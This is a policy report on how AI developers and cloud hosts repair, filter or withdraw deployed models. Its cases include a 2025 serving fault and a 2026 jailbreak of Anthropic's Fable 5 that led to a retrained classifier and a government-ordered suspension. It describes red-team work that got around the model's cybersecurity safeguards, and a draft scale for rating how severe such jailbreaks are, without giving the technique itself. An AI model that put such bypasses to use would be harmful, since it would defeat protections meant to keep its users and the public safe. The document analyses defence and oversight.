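Retraining the model is usually the slowest correction. The developer has to train the model further, repeat its tests and deliver the new weights to each host. Customers may then have to switch versions themselves, because retrained weights normally reach them as a new version with its own name. A bank that has approved Fable 5.1, for example, keeps using the uncorrected weights until it switches or the host retires that version.

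A classifier's operator can replace it without changing the model's name or weights, and customers don't have to change their software. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company made a new classifier for its non-emergency biology update of August 2026. The company revised the written rules for what the classifier should allow, asked experts for comments and prepared new training data from the rules. It then retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests.

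Instructions are the easiest thing to change. The company behind an application usually adds its own instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. Anthropic writes and publishes the system prompts for its own apps. On a cloud platform, the customer writes them, and neither AWS nor Google documents a way for Anthropic to add an emergency instruction to every customer's requests. A developer or host can only advise customers to change their prompts, as Microsoft did with Grok 4.

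A bug in the serving software, which includes the programs that choose each token and send each request to a suitable server, can spoil a model's answers even when its weights are correct. On Bedrock's Mantle engine, AWS has to approve and install any fix, because the engine accepts only updates with a valid signature. For OpenAI's models on Bedrock, AWS may also have to write the fix, because AWS describes the engine as its own.

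The table traces these steps on host-operated services. "Undocumented" marks a step that no public document describes, and "likely" marks an inference from who operates the service.

| Correction | Claude on Bedrock | Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | GPT models on Bedrock | GPT models in Azure OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Anthropic builds; approval undocumented; AWS installs | Anthropic builds; approval undocumented; Google likely installs | OpenAI builds; approval undocumented; AWS installs | OpenAI builds; approval undocumented; Microsoft likely installs |
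| Safety classifier | Anthropic builds; approval undocumented; AWS likely installs | Anthropic builds; approval undocumented; Google likely installs | Building and approval undocumented; AWS likely installs | Microsoft handles its own filters; undocumented for any OpenAI classifier |
| Instructions | Customer writes them; no emergency channel documented | Same | Same | Same |
| Serving software | Anthropic builds at least part; AWS approves and installs | Anthropic builds at least part; approval undocumented; Google likely installs | AWS builds at least part, approves and installs | Building and approval undocumented; Microsoft likely installs |

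Where Anthropic operates the service, it can take all three steps itself for everything except customers' instructions. But it doesn't always update every service at once. For example, it staggered the biology update.

### The routing fault of August and September 2025

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic was preparing to offer Claude Sonnet 4 with a context window of 1 million tokens. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic had configured some servers for the larger window, and on 5 August its routing software began sending them some ordinary, shorter requests. The answers to those requests got worse. Anthropic did not explain why servers configured for long texts handled short ones badly.

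According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the fault at first affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, caused many more requests to be misrouted. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16 percent.

The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages tended to go there too. Some people therefore got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30 percent of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

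The fault also reached the two services that hosts operated.

| | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock | Google's Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault began | 5 August | 12 August | 27 August |
| Share of requests sent to the wrong servers | 16% in the worst hour | 0.18% at peak | Under 0.0004% over the whole period |
| Fix complete | By 16 September | 18 September | 16 September |

At these rates, 160,000 of every million requests would go to the wrong servers at Anthropic, compared with 1,800 on Bedrock and fewer than four on Vertex AI. The comparison is rough because the Anthropic and Bedrock figures are peaks for Sonnet 4, while the Vertex AI figure covers nearly three weeks of requests.

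Anthropic first deployed a fix on 4 September. The fix had reached all of Anthropic's own service and Vertex AI by 16 September, but was still rolling out to Bedrock when Anthropic first published its postmortem. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* gives 18 September as the date the Bedrock rollout finished.

So Bedrock customers waited at least two days longer than Anthropic's direct customers for the complete fix. AWS's control of the machines may explain the delay, but so might extra testing or the small share of requests affected. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from three makers and has to check any infrastructure change on all of them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quoted a Google DeepMind engineer who wondered whether this flexibility was worth slower development.

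The fault lasted 37 days on Bedrock, and Anthropic had no fix to deliver for the first 23, so host control was not the main cause of the delay. Google's service had the complete fix by the date Anthropic gave for its own service. Anthropic gave only a latest date, so it may have finished earlier, but its own rollout evidently took time too.

The episode is also a poor guide to what AWS would do in an emergency, because a fault that spoiled fewer than one in 500 answers gave AWS little reason to interrupt its normal procedures. Anthropic did not disclose whether AWS asked for its own tests, or who installed the fix on either cloud. It described the whole rollout as its own work, but if developers have no access to Bedrock's serving accounts, AWS must have carried out at least the last step on Bedrock.

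Separation from Anthropic's systems can also protect a host's customers. On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its own servers that use Google's TPU chips, and Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or made obvious errors in code. At about the same time, an update to the way Claude selects tokens exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that prepares code to run on TPUs, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable next token. Neither fault affected Bedrock or Vertex AI.

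Anthropic could reverse both changes without any host's help, but doing so still took days or weeks. It undid the misconfiguration on 2 September, eight days after introducing it. It reversed the token-selection change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. It did the same for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing that users' complaints about that model fitted the same bug.

### What Anthropic could see of the fault

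Diagnosis caused much of the delay. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users complained online, but the three overlapping faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately link them to that day's load balancing change.

Anthropic's privacy rules made the bugs harder to find. They limit how and when its engineers can look at users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs.

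The problem is worse on a host-operated service, because Anthropic ordinarily receives no conversations. It asked users to report bad answers with a command in Claude Code or a thumbs-down button in its apps. An insurer's own application on Bedrock has no such feature unless the insurer builds one. The insurer's staff would take the complaint to AWS Support, and AWS does not publish how it decides whether a complaint concerns the model or when it passes one to Anthropic.

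Anthropic knew what share of requests had gone to the wrong servers on AWS's and Google's clouds. It did not explain where these figures came from, but AWS and Google could have supplied them without sharing customers' content. Counting which server handled each request does not require access to prompts or answers.

Such counts can reveal faults that outside tests would miss. After the incident, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. At Bedrock's peak misrouting rate, about two of every thousand independent test requests would have reached the wrong servers on average, and even those answers might have looked normal. On Vertex AI, a thousand requests would almost certainly have missed the fault.

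### The retrained classifier of June 2026

Soon after Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. The US government learned of their report and issued an order on 12 June 2026 that led Anthropic to suspend the model for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that the bypass was minor because less capable models, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also produce every result in Amazon's report.

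Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the technique, in close consultation with the government, and reported that it works in over 99 percent of cases. In a very small share of cases the model may still give some information, but Anthropic considers it too vague to help an attacker. The 99 percent figure applies only to the technique that Amazon reported, not to other ways of getting around the safeguards.

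Fable 5's wide safety margin already caused some harmless requests to be blocked, and the new classifier blocks more of them during routine coding and debugging. This affects even customers who never do security work, and they can't choose to keep the old classifier.

Amazon found the weakness and also helped fix it. Amy Herzog, the head of security at AWS, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the company's AI Red Team had worked with Anthropic to improve Fable's protections. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Herzog did not claim that AWS had a formal right to approve the classifier. But AWS decided whether to put Fable 5 back on sale, so its testers' opinion probably mattered regardless of the contract terms.

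Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reported that the researchers found both "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also attributes this finding to Anthropic, so the finding is weaker evidence than test results published by CAISI would be.

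The government lifted the order on 30 June, eighteen days after it was issued. Those eighteen days don't measure how long the correction took, because Anthropic did not disclose when the classifier was ready, and the model could not return while the order was in force.

Fable 5's return to Bedrock better shows what a host can do with preparation. On 30 June, Anthropic promised to restore the model on its own service the next day and on the three clouds "as quickly as possible". AWS announced that Bedrock would also have it the next day, with stronger safeguards, and it returned there on 1 July. AWS apparently had the new classifier ready at the same time as Anthropic. But Fable 5 was offline everywhere, so nobody had to replace a classifier on a service in use.

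The biology update five weeks later did involve a live service, and the clouds got it after Anthropic's own customers did. That update allowed more harmless requests, so the delay inconvenienced cloud customers without reducing their protection. A change meant to stop an attack in progress would be more urgent, and no public case shows how quickly AWS or Google would install one.

### The jailbreak severity scale

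Anthropic considered Amazon's technique minor, but the government responded with an order that took the model offline. Anthropic then proposed a common scale for judging such findings, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing. Through this programme, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos models for defensive security work.

Anthropic's draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four aspects of a jailbreak:

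- Capability gain: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different targets or types of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The assessor adds the scores to get a level. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The assessor may not lower the calculated level but may raise it, for example because the developer has no quick way to stop the technique.

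Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find this flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

Amazon's technique would probably score CJS-0 by this method if Anthropic is right that other available models could produce the same results. An official who doubted that claim would give it a higher score. The scale would have directed attention to a question both sides could test, though it would not have ended the disagreement by itself.

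The draft does not set a response time for each level. Anthropic's main promise about speed, in its redeployment announcement, covers only the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. For these, Anthropic will "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations" once it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. In May 2025, Anthropic had already reported that it had developed several rapid-response options and paid outside firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets.

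Herzog described the promises as Anthropic's "commitments and SLAs", but they lack what customers would expect from a service-level agreement. The time Anthropic takes to confirm the severity doesn't count, and there is no deadline for finishing the work.

The promises don't appear to bind the hosts either. If Anthropic began to install a new classifier on its own service within an hour and AWS installed it on Bedrock a week later, Anthropic would still have kept its promise. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale, but no published text requires them to install a correction within a set time. Their private contracts with Anthropic may require it.

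The think tank CNAS (2026) recommended that the US government create a standing process to receive reports of jailbreaks, assess their severity and decide on a proportionate response. CAISI and the National Security Agency would also meet model providers every month to compare the state of attacks and defences. Such a process would have to include the hosts as well as the developers to speed up corrections on Bedrock or Google's service.

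### *Deployment corrections* and the cloud

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts cybersecurity methods to AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release. It describes a four-stage process: prepare, monitor, carry out the correction, then recover and learn from it. It also lists five types of correction. Anthropic and AWS each hold some of the means to make these corrections on Bedrock.

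| Correction | Examples | Who can act for Claude on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an account, or admit only approved customers | AWS controls accounts; Anthropic chooses who gets Mythos |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | AWS sets quotas; Anthropic has a say over the largest |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter answers or shorten the context window | Anthropic writes classifiers; AWS likely installs them |
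| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications or limit the use of tools | Anthropic sets its usage policy; AWS can see the traffic |
| Shut down | Take the model off the market or cut the power | AWS can stop serving the model |

The paper acknowledges that a developer loses some control when a partner holds the weights. It recommends that developers require such partners to comply with the developer's decisions on corrections. It also recommends that developers, cloud companies and regulators agree on a shared plan before an incident, including who is responsible for what, when each must inform the others and how they make decisions.

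Nothing published shows that Anthropic has obtained this commitment from AWS or Google. The closest public example is AWS's agreement to apply OpenAI's retirement terms to GPT-6.1 Sol, but that agreement covers removing a model, not repairing it.

Uptime promises can also discourage a quick correction. O'Brien and colleagues suggested emergency exceptions so that a developer would not feel pressure to put a dangerous model back into service. On Bedrock, AWS is probably responsible for uptime, so its customer agreements would need the exception too.

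In one of the framework's examples, a model starts giving irrelevant answers at 1 a.m. When users mark more than 3 percent of answers as unsatisfactory, the system automatically cuts off all but a few essential customers. Staff identify the apparent cause by 5 a.m. and shut the model down. Anthropic had no signal this clear during the 2025 routing fault. Even with a perfect count of bad answers, a 3 percent threshold would have missed the fault in its first weeks, when it affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, and would never have caught it on Bedrock.

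The five types also fit some incidents better than others. Blocking Amazon's technique with a new classifier was a restriction on capabilities, much as the framework describes. The routing fault did not make the model dangerous. Customers needed a software repair, and restricting their access would have helped few of them. The framework includes repair but covers it in less detail than ways to limit access. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), kept the same list of corrections and stressed continuous logging and monitoring, which would have helped more in 2025.

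### Models that a host can alter itself

O'Brien and colleagues excluded models with openly available weights, because a developer can hardly enforce restrictions on copies that anyone can download. If the licence allows changes, a host that runs such a model can retrain it without asking the developer for permission or help.

Microsoft modified R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In 2025 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a US Senate hearing that the company had been able to "change the code in the model" and remove its "harmful side effects", according to Entrepreneur's *Microsoft Employees Are Banned From Using This Popular AI App*. Cyber Daily's *Microsoft says DeepSeek is banned for staff* noted that neither Smith nor Microsoft had said what the changes were.

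However, Microsoft had published a modified version of R1 that April. *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft trained R1 further on about 350,000 examples covering topics the original model avoided, plus 110,000 examples about safety and when to refuse a request. This changed the model's weights, not its code, so Smith's description was imprecise.

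The team tested the new version with about 3,300 prompts on blocked topics in 11 languages. The new version answered 99.3 percent of them, 2.2 times the rate of the original, which implies that R1 answered about 45 percent. When asked for the pros and cons of population control, R1 praised the Chinese government's policies, while Microsoft's version listed arguments on both sides. In a separate test with 320 harmful or otherwise problematic requests, the new version produced harmful content less than half as often as R1. Microsoft ran these tests itself and reported no loss of reasoning ability.

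Smith's statement is therefore true of at least one model Microsoft served on Azure. Microsoft had also offered R1 there since January, and it released its own version under a different name, MAI-DS-R1. There is no public evidence that Microsoft changed the model it sold as R1, so a customer who chose R1 could not assume Microsoft had removed anything.

AWS may be technically able to retrain Claude in the same way, since it holds the weights and says it has a copy of the developer's training software. But nothing public suggests that Anthropic permits AWS to alter Claude, and customers would have little reason to expect it. If Claude's weights need correcting, AWS has to wait for Anthropic.

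DeepSeek cannot require Microsoft to install a correction to R1. It can publish corrected weights, but Microsoft decides whether and when to use them. Moonshot AI is in the same position with its Kimi models. It can test and advise its hosts, but it cannot install an update for them.

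## Who can withdraw a model, and how quickly?

If a developer cannot repair a model fast enough, it can take the model out of service. Removal requires no new weights or classifier, so it should be faster than a correction, but on a host-operated service the developer still needs the host to act. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. Anthropic announced the suspension of its own service about three and a half hours after receiving the order. AWS announced the removal from Bedrock 36 minutes later.

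### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Google Cloud began selling Fable 5 the same day, and so did GitHub, the Microsoft-owned software platform, through its programming assistant Copilot.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. By Friday, officials wanted the model withdrawn. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quoted an official who said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic. A source at the company said it was given 90 minutes to take both models down, and no details of the threat, in a call at 1 pm Eastern time. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic's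 chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The accounts differ on how much Anthropic knew and how long it had to respond, but they agree that officials first asked for a voluntary withdrawal and did not get one.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was a letter to Amodei from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. It required Anthropic to get a government licence before exporting or transferring either model to any other country, or to a "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for non-compliance, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

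Anthropic cut off Americans too, though the letter did not require it, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Under US export rules, foreign persons include companies incorporated abroad and anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, even if they work in the United States. The order therefore covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, complained in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) that the order even stopped Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research.

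Checking nationality is harder still when a model is sold through a cloud. Suppose an American bank gives its programmers Fable 5 through Bedrock. AWS knows which company pays for the account, but it doesn't usually know which employee typed a prompt or that person's nationality. As the government read the order, use of the model by a single Canadian on a temporary visa in the bank's New York office would have broken it.

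Anthropic posted a suspension notice for its own service at 8:50 pm, and AWS posted its notice at 9:26 pm. According to the copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), AWS stated that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions". Axios reported that users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

The 36 minutes is the time between two announcements, so it only roughly measures AWS's speed. AWS did not disclose when Anthropic made its request or when the last region stopped serving the models. The removal was apparently complete less than five hours after the letter arrived, on a Friday evening.

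### Who had to switch it off

AWS had to do the removal on Bedrock because Anthropic's staff cannot access the machines there. Google presumably had to do the same on its managed service, though it does not appear to have published a timed notice.

Anthropic runs the inference for its models in Microsoft Foundry, so it could stop answering customers' requests there without Microsoft's help. GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot the same day, "following Anthropic's announcement", according to an editor's note that GitHub (2026) added to its launch post.

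A host can also block a model that it does not run. In Foundry and on Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the model but the host checks the credentials on every request, so either company can cut off access by itself. On Bedrock, only AWS is known to be able to do so. Anthropic has not described any way to disable a copy of Claude remotely.

| Service | Who could stop the model | Withdrawal, 12 June (Eastern time) | Return of Fable 5 |
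|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | Anthropic | Notice at 8:50 pm | 1 July |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Notice at 9:26 pm | 1 July, by 2:50 am on one route |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google (inferred) | No timed notice found | After 30 June; exact date unclear |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic or Microsoft | No timed notice found | After 30 June; exact date unclear |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub or Anthropic (inferred) | 12 June, hour unknown | 1 July |

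A withdrawal this fast leaves customers no time to test a replacement. Other Claude models stayed available, so a company could send its requests to Opus 4.8 if its software and its own rules allowed it.

### The return

Mythos 5 became available again first, to a few organisations. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that dropped the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the recipients as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure".

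The annex avoided the nationality problem because Anthropic only had to know which organisation a user worked for. It also gave the government a say over individual customers. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained under the original order.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic built an improved classifier and agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. These commitments included giving government testers early access to new models and their safeguards, and telling officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. After the controls were lifted, Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government over which other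 partners could have Mythos 5.

The Commerce Department had published no criteria for restoring access, so nobody outside the government could have predicted that date. On 18 June, four members of Congress had asked Lutnick for the criteria and timeline for restoring access, and who in the administration would decide. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), requested answers by 26 June.

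Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, got an answer from Fable 5 on Bedrock at 2:50 am Eastern on 1 July, when it was still 30 June in San Francisco. The request used the US inference profile, which lets AWS choose among three American regions. AWS now listed the model as active in five regions, up from two before the suspension.

Two other routes failed in the same test. Requests through the global profile returned a server error from Virginia and an error about data retention settings from Tokyo. The Tokyo error may have come from the tester's own account, because AWS applies retention settings separately in each region. The newer Mantle endpoint returned an error saying the model did not exist in each of the five regions tested. AWS may have restored its routes one at a time, but Classmethod had not tested Mantle before the suspension, so the Mantle fault could have been older.

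Amazon later announced, in an undated notice, that Fable 5 was available again through Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. GitHub (2026) announced the model's return to Copilot on 1 July. Google was probably slower than AWS. When Claude Sonnet 5 arrived on Google's platform, a Google Cloud forum post described Fable 5 only as "returning soon".

Microsoft made Claude in Foundry generally available on 29 June, while Fable 5 was still suspended (Virtualization Review, *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry*, 2026). Neither Microsoft nor Google appears to have published the exact date Fable 5 returned.

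AWS's quick restart suggests that it never had to delete the weights. The order concerned access, so AWS could comply by refusing requests while keeping the model in storage. This kind of withdrawal is easy to reverse, which helps if the order was a mistake, but it also means the developer's model can remain on the host's machines after both companies have announced its removal.

### An order to the developer, carried out by the host

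The government used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for something. Such letters take effect without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Every instruction in this letter was addressed to Anthropic. According to AWS's notice, it removed the models because Anthropic asked it to.

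The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence service of a country such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require licences for every foreign person worldwide.

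Lawyers also doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated remote use of cloud software as a service outside export controls, as long as the customer did not receive the underlying technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applied the same reasoning to Fable 5, because a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the weights. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which implies that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

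The department's best reply is probably that a model's answers can contain dangerous knowledge. Export rules define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thought this definition arguably covers some model outputs. The department could also cite distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on a large number of its answers. Neither argument easily justifies a ban on all foreign use, because most answers contain no dangerous knowledge. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

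AWS holds its own copies of the models it serves on Bedrock. This complicates Rozenshtein's argument that a control on the weights alone would not reach ordinary users, because the weights of a model served over an API never leave Anthropic's servers. Before the suspension, AWS listed Fable 5 as active in its Stockholm region as well as in Virginia. If a copy of the weights was in Sweden, an order covering only the weights could have interrupted Bedrock's European service, even if remote access does not count as an export.

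### If a host had refused or delayed

Anthropic could not have forced AWS to act that evening. It would have had to persuade AWS, threaten legal action or ask the government to step in. Meanwhile, people abroad would have kept using Fable 5 through Bedrock, and Anthropic might have been liable for exports it had no technical means of stopping.

The public contracts do not specify what AWS must do. AWS's retirement policy at the time had a 12-month minimum and no safety exception, so either another term allowed the removal or AWS accepted the risk of customer complaints. A term in the private supply contract between AWS and Anthropic could require AWS to remove a model on request, but neither company has published one.

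Anthropic (2024) set terms for people who use Claude through Google's Vertex AI. Such terms can limit what a customer may do with Claude, but they cannot require Google to switch it off, because they are an agreement between Anthropic and the customer.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig treated continued access to a suspended model as a practical risk. Its *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find out whether a supplier could still send their requests to a suspended model, and to check for routes through "managed services or secondary platforms". It also suggested recording when access stopped and which model replaced the suspended one.

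Export law would probably have put pressure on a host unwilling to withdraw the model, even though the letter named only Anthropic. The US Export Administration Regulations forbid anyone to transfer or service a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. AWS plainly knew about the order, so it would have taken a serious legal risk by continuing to serve foreigners if the government was right that access to Fable 5 was an export. Otherwise, AWS may have had no duty to stop. The Commerce Department could also have sent AWS a separate letter, as it had sent one to Anthropic within a day of Jassy's warning.

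AWS was unlikely to refuse in this case, because it sells to government agencies and its parent company had raised the alarm. A foreign host would be less certain to comply, because the US government would have less power over it and the host's own government might want the service to continue.

### Amazon as host, investor and source of the warning

Amazon ran Fable 5 on its cloud, supplied Anthropic with computing power and had invested at least $13 billion in it. Amazon's researchers found the flaw, its chief executive told the government, and its cloud division then removed the model. Amazon also had access to Mythos as a partner in Project Glasswing.

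*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gave the fullest account of the warning, based partly on two sources familiar with Amazon. Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw promptly. Jassy then mentioned it to White House officials during a call scheduled for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. According to these sources, Jassy stressed that the cyber capabilities of every frontier model were a concern, including models from other developers.

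Axios described a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report. Nolan noted a third version from Politico, whose source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. The differences matter for judging Amazon's motives, but the versions are partly compatible, since Amazon could have tested the model at the government's request and discussed the results in more than one call. Amazon's public statement does little to resolve the differences. The company said that governments often seek its advice on security risks because it is a leading cloud provider, and that it does not share details of those discussions.

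Companies other than Amazon also complained. Axios reported that at least five of them called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, but it did not name them or describe what they reported.

Critics questioned both the warning and the reaction to it. In the blog post *Amazon Told the White House to Kill Anthropic Fable Model*, the commentator flyingpenguin emphasised that Amazon had reported a model running on its own cloud. Herrera and Nolan quoted an Amazon engineer who said colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched". Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, had read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the sort of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response was disproportionate.

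Moussouris mainly criticizes the government. A host that finds a possible weakness in a model should be able to report it, and Amazon told the developer first. Amazon also seems to have had financial reasons to avoid a ban, which cost it sales of Fable 5 and threatened the value of its investment. But it sells competing models on Bedrock, including OpenAI's, and has a strong interest in its standing with the government. No public evidence shows that Amazon meant to harm Anthropic, or that Jassy expected an export ban.

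Developers need their hosts to test models, and on Bedrock they have to give the host the weights before it can serve a model. If a host's report can lead to a worldwide shutdown within about a day, a developer may be more reluctant to share early findings with the host. The R Street Institute asked whether the government now has a kill switch to use whenever a vulnerability surfaces, "regardless of who makes the claim". An agreed way to verify such reports would protect developers from exaggeration by competitors, and protect hosts that report real dangers from suspicion about their motives.

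### Cutting off one customer

Withdrawing a model removes it for everyone, while suspending a customer stops only that customer from using it. A host can suspend a customer without asking the developer.

AWS reserves the right to suspend a customer's access to a single model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks AWS's terms or the model developer's. It can also suspend access if the customer does not answer questions about suspected abuse, which AWS sends to the email address on the account. A company that doesn't read that mailbox could therefore lose access to a model it had used properly. AWS's abuse policy does not set a minimum notice period or mention an appeal, though it refers customers with questions to AWS Support.

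On Bedrock, AWS enforces Anthropic's usage policy against people whose requests Anthropic never sees. Anthropic can ask AWS to investigate a customer, but it has little evidence to offer. On the services it operates, Anthropic can cut off a customer directly.

Governments can also ask a developer to cut off a single customer. According to Herrera and Nolan, US officials asked Anthropic several weeks before the June order to end one global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic said that it quickly did so. News reports suggested the company was SK Telecom of South Korea, which denied having any links to China. Anthropic could cut off one organisation because it gave Mythos only to a list of approved users, but Fable 5 had no such list.

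Microsoft's action against an Israeli military unit is the best-known example of a cloud company disabling services for a single customer. In August 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft prohibits the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Smith said the company had relied on its own business records to investigate, without looking at the customer's content.

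Microsoft took about seven weeks to act after the newspaper's report, while the removal of Fable 5 took a few hours. The comparison is imperfect, because Microsoft had to establish what the customer was doing, while AWS only had to carry out a request. Microsoft also did not withdraw a model. Its action shows that a host can enforce its own rules against a powerful government customer. It does not show whether Microsoft would consult OpenAI before cutting off a customer's access to GPT, because the announcement did not identify the AI services involved.

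A suspension by one host does not stop a customer from moving to another. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the August article and that it planned to use AWS instead.

### Whom other legal powers bind

The European Commission can also request, under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, withdraw the model or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. A provider that does not comply with a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

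The AI Act defines a "provider" as the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Anthropic is Claude's provider, even when a customer buys Claude through Bedrock. A European order would therefore probably work as the American one did. The Commission would address the order to Anthropic, which would ask its hosts to act. If a host delayed, Anthropic would again have to answer for a service it did not run.

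A European restriction would be easier to apply selectively. It would concern the EU market, and hosts already know where their business customers are established and which region handles each request. AWS could block accounts registered in the EU, which is far simpler than checking the citizenship of everyone who uses an application. Turning off its European regions would not be enough, because a customer in Frankfurt might still be able to call Claude in Virginia.

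A government can also bar some customers from using a model. Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. Anthropic has challenged the label in court. The duty to stop fell on the agencies and contractors, so AWS did not have to remove anything, and Claude remained available to everyone else.

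The US export order was the broadest of these measures in practice. It named one company and targeted foreigners, but it stopped Americans from using the models too. It also needed little preparation. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to.

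### Should hosts be enforcers?

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies should play a larger role in AI regulation by securing AI systems, keeping records for governments, verifying what customers are doing and acting against those who break the rules. The paper is mainly about customers that rent computing power to train or run their own models. A cloud provider can refuse to supply these customers with the chips that a dangerous system depends on.

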